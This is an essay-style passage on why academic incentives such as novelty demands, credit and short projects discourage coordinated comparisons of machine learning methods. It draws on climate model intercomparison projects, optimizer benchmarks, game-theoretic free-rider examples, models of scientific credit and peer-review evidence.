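# Why academic incentives work against coordinated comparison in machine learning

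## What a coordinated comparison is

In a coordinated comparison, several research groups run their own methods or models under one agreed protocol and share the outputs. The protocol fixes the inputs, settings, computing budget, measurements and format of the results. Climate scientists have compared their models this way since about 1990. Machine learning researchers, including those who work on AI safety, rarely do, even where anyone can download the code, data and models. One possible reason is company secrecy. Another is that university researchers may earn credit (acceptance of papers, citations, jobs, grants) mostly for other kinds of work.

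### How researchers build and publish a method

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer repeatedly runs the model on example data, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A method is a procedure for some part of this process. For example, the optimizer is the rule that uses the measured error to decide how to adjust the parameters, and most developers of language models have long used one called AdamW. Someone who proposes a better optimizer writes the code, trains some models with it and others with AdamW, and reports how much sooner the models trained with the new optimizer reach the same quality. AdamW is then the baseline, the existing method that the new one is compared with.

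Optimizers have settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's parameters. Tuning means searching for the settings that make a method perform best, usually by training the same model many times with different values. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made the AdamW baseline up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe. The inventors of several newer optimizers had also reported twofold speedups over AdamW.

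The inventors write up such a result as a method paper, one whose main contribution is a new technique. Its centrepiece is usually a table in which the new method beats the baselines, ideally with a state-of-the-art (SOTA) result, the best anyone has published on that test. The inventors send the paper to one of the large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS or ICML, which count for as much in this field as journals do in most others. A few anonymous reviewers read it and recommend acceptance or rejection.

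Papers on AI alignment go to the same conferences. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. One widely used technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Researchers use many such judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers get higher predicted scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Anyone who proposes a variant of RLHF must pick a baseline, tune both methods, run the tests and write the paper, just as the inventor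 of an optimizer must.

### The four parts

A good example of a coordinated comparison is the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) in climate science, which began in 1990 on computers from the US Department of Energy. Each group used its own atmospheric model to simulate the same decade, 1979 to 1988. As Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020) recount in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, every group had to use the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, the same solar constant and the same level of carbon dioxide, and to return its results in a standard format. Teams then analysed the outputs in 26 subprojects. By 1995, 31 modelling groups had taken part, almost the whole field.

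A coordinated comparison like this one has four parts: a fixed experimental design, common inputs, a standard output format, and outputs open to outside analysts.

A fixed design specifies which experiments every group runs and for how long, but it need not specify everything. The organisers of AMIP's second phase found that the models differed too much for a single set of rules, so they divided the protocol into requirements, which every group had to follow, and recommendations.

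Common inputs matter because a difference in results could otherwise come from the data each group used. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather forecasting project that tests for this with two streams of forecasts. In one, each weather centre starts from its own estimate of the state of the atmosphere, and in the other, all of them start from the same European estimate. By comparing the streams, analysts can tell how much a forecast depends on its starting point.

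Nobody can analyse thirty models in a reasonable time unless their output is in a standard format. PCMDI, the US programme that has supported AMIP, issued *AMIP II Standard Model Output*, which has separate tables for monthly means, six-hourly fields, daily global averages and fixed geographical data.

Openness changed the most in practice. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that before intercomparison projects, the people who analysed a climate model were generally those who had built it or their close collaborators. CMIP, AMIP's successor for models that join atmosphere and ocean, opened its data gradually. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues note that only a few modelling groups had access to data from its early phases. Any student or researcher could use data from the third phase on. "Open to outside analysts" must therefore at least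 mean open to people who did not produce the output.

Machine learning models can go through the same procedure. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports an AMIP-style comparison of eight AI climate models from six groups, including Google Research and NVIDIA. The groups could design their models freely but had to train them only on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and only on the years 1979 to 2014. Each group then ran five simulations of the climate up to 2024, so the last ten years tested the models on unseen data. The protocol also excluded carbon dioxide as an input, because its concentration rises so steadily that a model could use it to infer the date and memorise when past El Niños occurred.

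Outsiders soon used the public outputs. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Boston University, compared five of the AI models with five conventional ones over 1979 to 2014. Monthly land temperature varied much less among the AI models than among the conventional ones (a variance of 0.73 against 2.18 kelvin squared). The team suggests this is probably because all of the AI models had learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5. If so, the common input that made the comparison fair also made the models look more certain than they should, and analysts needed the raw outputs to notice this.

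### Neighbouring kinds of study

A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their score on a shared test. Entrants compete for the score, and leaderboards often keep little other record of what the methods did. AMIP's founders wanted to find and explain the differences between models, which requires more than a single score. Developers may also game the ranking by fitting their methods to the aggregate score, as Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) warn in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*.

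In a replication, researchers (usually not the original authors) test one published claim again. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has called for such work since 2018. A replication can show that a method does not produce its claimed gain, but that result may not show how the method ranks against others.

A literature review gathers results that already exist. A US panel on climatic variation did this in 1975, when it compared the simulations that various groups had available. The comparison had no protocol, so a reader could not tell whether two models gave different results because of their physics or because their builders had set them up differently.

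The neutral comparison study is the closest relative, and statisticians have worked out its rules in some detail. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, set three criteria:

- The comparison itself is the main point of the article, which does not introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the competing methods six months earlier is a doubtful judge.
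- The authors choose the measures, the methods and the data sets in a rational way.

Boulesteix and colleagues want such studies because of what they found in a survey of seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning from 2010 to 2012. The survey found 55 articles that compared two or more classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones. None of the 43 reported that its new method did worse than the old ones, while 5 of the other 12 named no clear winner. The sample covers one topic in hand-picked journals and does not include conferences. Still, it is hard to attribute 43 out of 43 to talent. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest other explanations. Authors may choose data sets where their idea works, refine it on those same data, and look for bugs when their own code does poorly but accept a poor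 result from a rival's.

A team that runs everything itself avoids the conflict of interest, but it has to know every method about equally well. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, a later paper from the same line of work, defines neutral researchers as having no preferred method and, at least as a group, roughly equal experience with each. In a coordinated comparison nobody is neutral. Each method's own advocates, who know it well and want it to succeed, run it under a protocol that holds everyone to the same rules.

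### Three hard cases

Arena, a company that runs a public ranking of chatbots, has many entrants and a published procedure. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the company turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the usual basis for reward models in RLHF. Each chatbot *i* has a strength *s<sub>i</sub>*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

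*s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*).

Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by the strengths that best fit the votes. The two models in a battle get the same request, but across battles each model gets different requests from different visitors, so the inputs are common only on average. Under the company's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer may also choose the standing instructions for its model and may test several unreleased variants before releasing one. Arena publishes its ranking code and a portion of its prompts and votes, but not the full conversation logs, so outsiders can check the ranking calculations on that portion but can't study most of what the models wrote.

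A competition with fixed compute budgets comes closer to a coordinated comparison. Suppose the organisers set the training tasks, the hardware and the number of tuning attempts, and several teams enter their own methods, as in AlgoPerf, a contest among optimizers. The teams then share a design and inputs, and no team can win by tuning its method more than its rivals do. Whether the competition is a coordinated comparison depends on the outputs. It is one if the organisers release the full training records in a common form, because other people can then investigate questions that the contest did not score. If they release only the final ranks, the competition is a leaderboard, even though its rules are strict.

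In the third case, one team re-runs ten published methods, as Wen and colleagues did. They trained language models of four sizes, up to 1.2 billion parameters, with AdamW and ten rival optimizers, and tuned each optimizer separately. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned baseline, and at the largest size the lead shrank to about 1.1 times. They released the code and the training records. The study has all four parts, but a single team at Stanford, rather than several groups, wrote the protocol and ran every method. That makes it a neutral comparison study, or nearly one. Three of its four authors had helped to invent Sophia, one of the ten optimizers, which fits poorly with the second criterion above, although the study did not reproduce the twofold speedup first reported for Sophia.

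Semenov and colleagues ran their own comparison of optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues at Stanford. They ranked the optimizer Mars ahead of Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. The Stanford team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model reads before each update, and some of it to how widely each team searched for learning rates. Under a joint protocol, the two teams would have had to choose a batch size, or agree to vary it, before either published a ranking.

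In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, but each company ran its own internal evaluations, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). This safety research also fell just short of a coordinated comparison, because only two companies took part and they had no common protocol.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that academic rewards would leave most such comparisons undone even if no company kept anything secret. The proposed explanation is four incentives: reviewers want novelty, authors want a state-of-the-art result, projects are short, and replication earns little credit. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) make part of this case in *Position*, an ICML paper, arguing that the field does not see neutral comparisons and replications as contributions equal to a new method. Because the paper argues an opinion, the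 four incentives still need separate evidence.

The best available test of whether secrecy explains the lack of coordinated comparisons is to look at subfields where secrecy matters little, because the methods are published, the code and data are public, and a university can afford the experiments. Small-scale optimizer research fits well. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's chips, which they estimated to be roughly equivalent to 12 NVIDIA H100s. If coordinated comparisons turned out to be common in such subfields, that would count against the claim that academic incentives discourage them, and secrecy would look like the better explanation for their absence elsewhere. If they are rare there too, secrecy cannot be the main cause in those subfields, but academic incentives might not be either. The cause could also be a lack of money, a lack of staff to maintain an archive, or a belief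 that public benchmarks are already enough.

AIMIP shows that machine learning models, including some from large companies, can be run under a common protocol without special difficulty. But two researchers at a German polar institute and the European weather centre proposed the project, and its organisers took the design, the file conventions and much of the analysis software from climate science.

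A small count of alignment papers seems to support the claim. Navaie coded ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim. Even with so few papers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is only 27.8%. But the measure is harsh, because other people usually replicate a result after it appears, so a paper can hardly cite a replication of its own main finding. A score near zero would be likely even in a field that checked its work diligently.

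Boulesteix and colleagues observe, however, that good comparison studies usually attract many readers and citations, and Herrmann and colleagues report the same of their own empirical papers that were hard to publish. So if academic rewards do keep researchers away from comparisons, they probably do so before a paper can be cited, when a student decides whether to begin the work or a reviewer decides whether it counts as a contribution.

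## Why research groups stay out of comparisons that would help them all

The argument that academic incentives discourage coordinated comparisons has four premises:

1. A comparison helps every group in the field, including those that stayed out.
2. Joining costs a group more than the credit it earns.
3. Groups respond to credit.
4. Nobody else pays the difference.

If all four hold, each group does best when the others do the work, and the comparison may never happen. Economists call this a free-rider problem.

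### Ten groups and one comparison

In a hypothetical example, ten groups each have a method for the same task. Joining a comparison takes a group three months of one researcher's work and earns it credit that it values at one month of work. If at least six groups join, every group saves 2.5 months of work, for instance by not having to re-run rival methods before choosing a baseline. This includes the groups that stayed out, because the results are public. If fewer than six join, the comparison covers too few methods to save anyone time.

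A group that joins is therefore two months down before it counts any saving. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on the other nine groups:

| Other groups that join | Net gain from joining (months) | Net gain from staying out (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −2 | 0 |
| exactly 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no group could do better by changing only its own decision. In one, nobody joins, because a group that joined alone would lose two months. In the other, exactly six join. If one of the six left, the comparison would not happen and that group would gain nothing instead of 0.5 months. If one of the four outsiders joined, it would gain 0.5 months instead of 2.5. Together, the ten groups are 13 months better off when six join than when none do (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 2.5).

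In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed games of this kind, in which each person can make a fixed contribution and the good is provided only if enough people do. They found that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium, but McBride (2003) points out that there can also be worse equilibria.

So the groups partly face a coordination problem. There are 210 ways to choose six groups out of ten, and every group would rather be among the four left out. In *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, Hampton (1987) objected to treating all such problems as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. Hampton argued that when a good arrives in a single step, the game is closer to "battle of the sexes", where the players all want to agree but prefer different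 agreements. According to *Hampton on Free Riding* (Sollars, 2003), Hampton thought people could reach a good outcome more easily in such a game.

The research groups would still have to talk before any of them joined. A group benefits from joining only if exactly five others join, because it then raises the number from five to six. Joining takes two months of the group's time, net, and saves it 2.5 months in that case, so the group must be more than 80% sure (2 ÷ 2.5) that exactly five others will join. If the groups decide independently, each with the same probability of joining, the chance of exactly five others joining is never above 26%, so no group joins.

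Doubt about how many groups the comparison needs makes this worse. McBride predicts that slightly more doubt about this threshold raises participation when people value the good highly and lowers it when they don't. In the example, a decisive group gains only half a month, so even slight doubt can make joining not worthwhile.

An organiser could collect conditional promises, so that no group starts work until six have signed. Signing then carries no risk of wasted work. Palfrey and Rosenthal studied a similar rule, under which contributors get their contribution back if too few people contribute. But such a rule still allows equilibria in which too few groups sign. If only three have signed, for example, a fourth signature wouldn't be enough to start the work, so no group has a reason to add it.

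### Changing one number at a time

Any one of three changes would make a group better off joining, whatever the others do: a subsidy worth more than two months of work for each group that joins, credit worth more than three months, or a reduction in the work required to less than one month. Each group would then get more from joining than it puts in, even if the comparison fails, so all ten would join, which is more than the comparison needs. A funder who could choose six groups and pay each for slightly over two months would spend a little more than 12 months' worth of money to save the field 25 months of work.

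Suppose instead that a group expects to lose one month's worth of credit, on average, from seeing its published claim fail under the common protocol. Joining then sets the group back three months net, which is more than the 2.5 it could save. This rules out the six-group outcome and leaves only "nobody joins", although six joining would still leave the ten groups seven months better off in total. Any expected loss above half a month has this effect. An organiser can't solve this version of the problem by collecting promises, so somebody has to offer the groups more money or more credit.

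The threshold of six also makes the example somewhat optimistic. Suppose instead that there is no threshold, and each group that joins saves every group a quarter of a month. If all ten joined, each would end up half a month ahead. But a group's own decision to join would save it only a quarter of a month and set it back a net two months. No group would join, whatever the others did, so this version is a true prisoner's dilemma. Real comparisons probably fall somewhere in between, since two or three groups can't say much about a field, but the eighth and ninth still add something.

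### Objections to the premises

The first premise requires only that outsiders get much of the benefit of a comparison, and they will if the outputs are open. Participants may also find bugs in their own code, see how rivals set up their methods, and get the results early. These benefits can be counted against the burden of joining, so they don't contradict the premise.

Organisers could instead share the outputs only with participants, much as only a few modelling groups had access to data from the early phases of CMIP. In the ten-group example, this stops free riding. Once five groups have joined, each of the others wants to join, and all ten joining is stable. But the total gain is 5 months instead of 13, and outside analysts get nothing.

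The second premise fits how careers in machine learning work. In *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, a summary of a workshop at NeurIPS 2019, Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues write that the number of accepted papers decides whether professors get tenure and affects when students graduate and what jobs they get. Papers that analyse earlier work without adding new results take time to write, and few venues accept them. A group that spends three months on a comparison also gives up whatever those months would have added to its next method paper.

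However, Boulesteix and colleagues observed that good comparison papers attract many citations. Work that isn't first can also earn more than scientists expect. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in structural biology, in which teams had independently worked out the shape of the same molecule, usually a protein, and were about to publish. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or 44% of the total for both papers.

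I don't think this rescues the credit for joining, for three reasons.

Ten groups that write a joint paper have to share its citations. Groups also act on the credit they expect, and the 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected that losing a race to publish would leave a paper with 59% fewer citations. The losing teams in these races had finished a new result at almost the same time as the winners, whereas a comparison begins after the methods are public. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after another team had published.

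Many researchers care more about being right than about being cited, but the third premise may still hold. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, agree that most scientists mean well, but argue that bad habits can spread anyway. Labs that publish more place more of their students in jobs, and the students keep the habits they learned, so these habits can spread even if nobody thinks about credit.

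Credit also appears to change how people work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) compared proteins at the 90th percentile of expected citations with proteins at the 10th. Researchers finished the highly citable proteins over two months sooner, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of quality. The pattern was weaker in federally funded "structural genomics" groups, which publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals and care less about being first. Scientists choose where they work, so the groups may differ in more than funding.

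The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because funders sometimes do pay. Governments funded the structural genomics groups, and the US government gave climate groups computer time for AMIP. Funders can have good reason to do so, since Hill and Stein (2025), in the published version of their paper, put the cost of improving low-quality protein structures at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. Their SIEPR policy brief, *Race to the bottom*, recommends subsidies for collaborative research as one way to reduce the rush.

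Smaldino and McElreath note that funders may expect published papers in return for their money. That might explain why funding for comparisons is rare, but it doesn't show that there is none, so the premise has to be checked field by field. The argument predicts that comparisons will appear mostly in fields where the premise fails.

### Models of scientific credit

Philosophers and scientists have built several models of how credit shapes research. These models help explain why joining a coordinated comparison might earn a research group so little credit, although none of them describes such a comparison.

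Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the priority rule, the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Suppose one of two possible routes to a vaccine is more promising. Researchers who want credit will mostly choose that route, but some will take the other because they would share the credit with fewer people. Strevens argues that the rule divides researchers efficiently between the routes when a second success adds little to the first.

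That assumption is reasonable for a vaccine, and perhaps for inventing an optimizer, but it fits badly when the question is how good the optimizer is. When two studies rank Mars and Muon in opposite orders, the second is valuable because it disagrees with the first.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the first team contributes everything only if its finding is real. Peer reviewers check whether an experiment looks sound but don't repeat it, and other scientists have little reason to. A successful replication isn't new, and journals often treat a failed one as inconclusive. In 2011 a leading psychology journal published apparent evidence of extrasensory perception. When three labs failed to reproduce it, the journal rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications, successful or not.

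Romero has controlled experiments and classical significance tests in mind. Machine learning reviewers also seldom retrain the models in a paper. But repeating a small training run from public code is much easier than recruiting a thousand volunteers, and a failure can be easier to interpret. If a well-tuned baseline matches the new method, that is a useful result in itself.

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, asks how long a scientist should work on a result before publishing it. Let *p* be her own estimate of the probability that the result will hold up, and *λ*(*p*) the number of studies she can finish per unit of time if she insists on that level. Higher standards slow her down, and certainty would take forever. Reviewers accept an accurate result with probability *β* and an erroneous one with probability *α*. The two kinds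 of paper earn credit *c<sub>a</sub>* and *c<sub>e</sub>*. Her expected credit per unit of time is

*C*(*p*) = *λ*(*p*) [*c<sub>a</sub>βp* + *c<sub>e</sub>α*(1 − *p*)].

The value to society has the same form, with social value in place of credit. Heesen assumes that accurate results earn credit in proportion to their social value, while errors are worth less to society than to their author. The *p* that earns the most credit is therefore never higher than the *p* that is best for society, and is usually lower.

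Heesen uses the speed curve *λ*(*p*) = 1 − *p*² as an illustration. Suppose that reviewers accept all accurate papers and half of the erroneous ones, accepted papers earn the same credit whether or not they are accurate, and errors are worth nothing to society. Society does best if the scientist aims for *p* ≈ 0.58, but she earns the most credit at *p* ≈ 0.33, where she finishes a third more studies than at 0.58.

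Imperfect review is a safe assumption in machine learning. Sodhani and colleagues cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment suggesting that most of the conference's papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. Other parts of Heesen's model fit the field less well. Heesen's scientist publishes as soon as she reaches her chosen *p*, while machine learning researchers usually work towards a conference deadline. Heesen also excludes cases where evidence arrives in a few large batches with predictable effects, as it may with expensive training runs.

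In the model, Heesen counts a result as accurate if nobody tries to reproduce it. In a field with few comparisons, a careless result can therefore hold up for years, and a group that joins a comparison puts its own earlier papers at risk.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs testing hypotheses, of which one in ten was true. Careful labs made fewer errors but finished fewer studies, and journals accepted new findings only if they were positive. At each step an old lab closed, and a new one copied the methods of the most successful lab in a random sample of ten, with small variations. Over time the labs became less careful and published more false findings, even though no lab chose its methods strategically. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication lost the original lab 100 times the credit it had gained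 from the finding.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, replications temporarily rose to nearly 100% of studies, because journals in the model accept every replication, however careless. Eventually the labs became so careless that they could easily produce new positive findings, which earned twice as much as replications. The original conclusion still held, but the result suggests that if universities simply rewarded researchers for the number of comparisons they joined, many of those comparisons might be bad.

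Much of the simulation resembles machine learning. Students learn from their supervisors and need accepted papers to get jobs. A positive finding is a new method that beats its baseline, and being careful includes tuning that baseline properly, which Sodhani and colleagues say researchers sometimes neglect. However, the simulation doesn't include people who use the published methods. Most developers of language models kept using AdamW through years of claims that other optimizers were better, so unreliable papers don't always change what people do.

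Copying also makes the six-group outcome in the example less secure. The outcome is stable if each group considers only whether it would gain by leaving. But the six participants end up half a month ahead, while the four outsiders end up 2.5 months ahead. If new groups copy the most successful ones, they will copy the outsiders, and the comparison will collapse once participation falls below six. Smaldino and McElreath similarly argue that everyone gains from the knowledge careful research produces, but the careful lab gains no advantage over its competitors. They doubt that scientists can solve this problem without changes to the institutions that hire and fund them.

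## Novelty as a test for acceptance

In machine learning, credit mostly begins with an accepted paper, so a group deciding whether to join a comparison has to guess how reviewers will judge it. Reviewers look for novelty, which means something earlier papers don't contain. This can be a new method, such as an untried optimizer, a new finding about old methods, as when Wen and colleagues re-tested AdamW's rivals, or a new test, such as a data set or a protocol. A coordinated comparison offers no new method. Its organisers can claim a new test the first time they run it, and everyone involved can claim a new finding if the results are surprising.

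### What the conferences ask for

The reviewer instructions for 2026 define novelty broadly. ICML asks reviewers to score originality from 1 to 4, separately from soundness, presentation and significance, and tells them that originality need not mean an entirely new method. A paper that offers "novel insights by evaluating existing methods" is "equally valuable". NeurIPS uses almost the same words. ICLR, the third large general conference, asks whether a paper contributes new knowledge, and tells reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not in itself a reason to reject it. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, asks reviewers to rate a criterion called novelty.

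All three large conferences therefore accept comparisons of existing methods in principle, provided that the comparison yields new insights. If several groups run a comparison and find that the methods rank as everyone had assumed, the field still benefits, but a reviewer will struggle to name a new insight. The groups also have to agree to a fixed protocol before they know the result, whereas an inventor whose method fails can change it and try again.

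A conference could remove this risk by judging the protocol before anyone runs it. Pre-registration, in which researchers publish a study's design in advance, is a partial version of this. But *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has not caught on in the field, despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it.

Comparison papers have long been unusual. A programme chair of an earlier ICML wrote in the blog post *ICML Posters and Scope* that new algorithms were plausibly the most common subject of its papers. Papers that only compared existing algorithms were "relatively rare but potentially valuable" and had to meet high standards.

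### What reviewers reward

Reviewers may not follow their instructions. Most of the evidence on what they do comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Authors think novelty is worth stressing. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) annotated 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS. Novelty was one of the six values that authors used most often to justify their work, along with performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency and building on past work.

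In 2022 and 2023, ICLR reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) compares each score with acceptance decisions, using the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers closely agreed. The rating matched the decision, with high-rated papers accepted and low-rated papers rejected, for 93.5% of papers on technical novelty and 97% on empirical novelty.

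These figures exaggerate the effect of novelty. The samples leave out the papers in the middle, where decisions are hardest, and a reviewer who likes a paper may score it higher on everything. Liu and Zhai found signs of this halo effect. One automated system rates a paper's novelty from its title, its abstract and a summary of related work. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty (1 would mean the same order). When Liu and Zhai replaced the summary with one for a different paper, chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The system's ratings evidently depended little on earlier work, so the reviewers' scores probably reflect general quality as well as novelty.

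In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) searched the ICLR 2025 reviews for words such as "incremental" and "prior work", picked the 200 papers whose reviews discussed novelty most, and dropped 18 false matches. ICLR had accepted 50 of the remaining 182, or 27%, compared with about 32% of all submissions that year. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the sample has no matched group of papers whose reviews didn't discuss novelty. The data are more useful for showing how reviewers judge novelty. Many check a paper's claims against earlier work and separate conceptual advances from improvements in implementation. Separating the two could hurt a comparison whose main finding is that a baseline was badly tuned.

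Studies of larger samples disagree about how much novelty matters:

- Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, found that originality and soundness were the two aspects least correlated with reviewers' overall recommendations. But the correlation for soundness was 0.01, and reviewers can hardly be indifferent to whether a paper is correct, so these scores may not capture what moved them.
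- *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that most ICLR reviews with a score above 6 made no negative comment on novelty, though they often tolerated flaws in the experiments or the discussion of related work.
- Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that the overall rating correlated most strongly with the score for "contribution", followed by soundness. Contribution is broader than novelty, since a useful comparison could score well on it.

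*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) points to other influences. Among papers with low or borderline scores, authors who replied to reviewers faster and at greater length had more success. This is a correlation, and replying may be easier when the paper is stronger.

Even a mild preference for new methods could affect which papers are accepted, because many score near the cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) covers 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 and models acceptance as a cutoff on the average score. If one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper had moved their rating by one level, the decision would have flipped for about 30% of submissions.

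None of these studies separates papers that propose a method from papers that compare existing ones. The closest evidence comes from ACL, the main conference on language processing. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* that papers with less common types of contribution were once at a disadvantage there. In 2023 the organisers matched papers to reviewers who were comfortable with the type of contribution, and the disadvantage did not persist. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that comparison papers do worse partly because they get the wrong reviewers, which a conference can fix without changing its criteria.

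### Where a comparison would fit

NeurIPS now has authors declare a contribution type for each paper. The 2026 main track has five: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. NeurIPS expects most papers to fall under General, and the type is final after submission.

Karl and colleagues had asked for more negative results two years earlier. They distinguish new methods that fail to beat the state of the art from existing methods that perform worse than expected. They think papers about existing methods are already better regarded, but argue that researchers rarely re-implement and benchmark these methods because a new method has a much better chance of publication. They offer this as an opinion, without figures, and admit that reviewers had rejected some of their own papers for lack of competitive results.

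The new category may not help much. NeurIPS says its bar for significance and originality is high, and it requires a negative result to contradict a widely held belief. For example, a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear boundary could be rigorous, clear and important, but NeurIPS says it would fail on originality because readers already know the result or would not be surprised by it. The rule is reasonable because most ideas fail and few of the failures are informative.

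Wen and colleagues' study would probably have qualified because it contradicted several published claims of twofold speedups, but a comparison that confirmed the usual ranking would not qualify. Its authors would do better to choose General, where reviewers are supposed to value evaluations of existing methods equally. However, none of the ten example papers NeurIPS gives for the main track is mainly a comparison of rival methods.

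The Evaluations & Datasets track is a more natural home. NeurIPS invites replications and audits of earlier evaluations there, as well as "systematic analyses of systems on datasets" and analyses of machine learning competitions. Reviewers may not demand that a new benchmark beat a baseline. They still have to look for new insights or a new empirical methodology, however, so the unsurprising comparison is in a weak position here too. (NeurIPS also has an MLRC track for replications, and some researchers have proposed a separate track for refutations.)

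The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) does not require novelty. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Reviewers who are unsure about readers' interest should assume it exists. They may not reject a paper because its method isn't "novel enough" or doesn't set a new state of the art. A systematic study of how well a method holds up could pass, though a class report that just re-runs a published experiment could still fail. A comparison that confirms what everyone assumed would probably pass too, because many readers would want to know it had been confirmed.

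TMLR still considers novelty when it awards distinctions. It gives its "Featured" certification to papers with significant and novel contributions, and tells reviewers that such a paper would probably have earned a talk or similar honour at a top conference. Another certification lets authors present their paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. A comparison without a certification is still published, but may bring its authors less credit than a conference paper would.

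If coordinated comparisons are still rare even though TMLR, a respected journal, would publish them, then rejection by reviewers can't be the only obstacle. Researchers also need a reason to do the work. Karl and colleagues similarly note that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning has seen little activity in recent years.

### Proposing a protocol and adopting one

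Judging papers by novelty could also discourage groups from using each other's protocols. A group that designs a protocol can write a paper about it because the test is new, while a group that runs its method under someone else's protocol gets at most another row in a results table. If credit works like this, the field should end up with many protocols and few users for each, whereas AMIP needed many groups to use the same one.

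Some recent figures fit this prediction. Xu and colleagues found that submissions to ICLR's datasets-and-benchmarks area grew by 459% between 2024 and 2026, while total submissions grew by about 160%. But novelty may not be the reason for the faster growth, since language models keep saturating the old tests and developers need harder ones.

An earlier study offers evidence against the idea that the pursuit of novelty drives every group to its own test. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues tracked which data sets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that communities working on the same task concentrated on fewer data sets over time, many of which came from a small number of elite institutions.

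The two findings are compatible, because researchers can propose many data sets and adopt only a few. The ICLR figures are newer, but they cover proposals, whereas Koch and colleagues counted use. A method paper also loses no novelty by using a popular data set, because the method is what's new, and a familiar data set makes its advantage easier to see. Adopting a data set fixes only the inputs, though, while adopting a full protocol also takes away a group's choice of computing budget, tuning and measurements. The argument may therefore still hold for protocols, even though it fails for data sets.

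The argument that novelty requirements discourage coordinated comparison is most convincing for repeated runs of the same protocol. Successive phases of AMIP and CMIP let climate scientists see whether newer models improve on older ones. Optimizer researchers would need something similar to find out whether their field makes progress from year to year. Yet NeurIPS has reviewers of competition proposals ask whether each one is "meaningfully different from prior competitions and earlier iterations". Even TMLR, in its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, rules out papers that merely re-implement an idea that others have already reproduced. Under such rules, later runs of a protocol have to find something surprising to count as new.

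### The case for novelty

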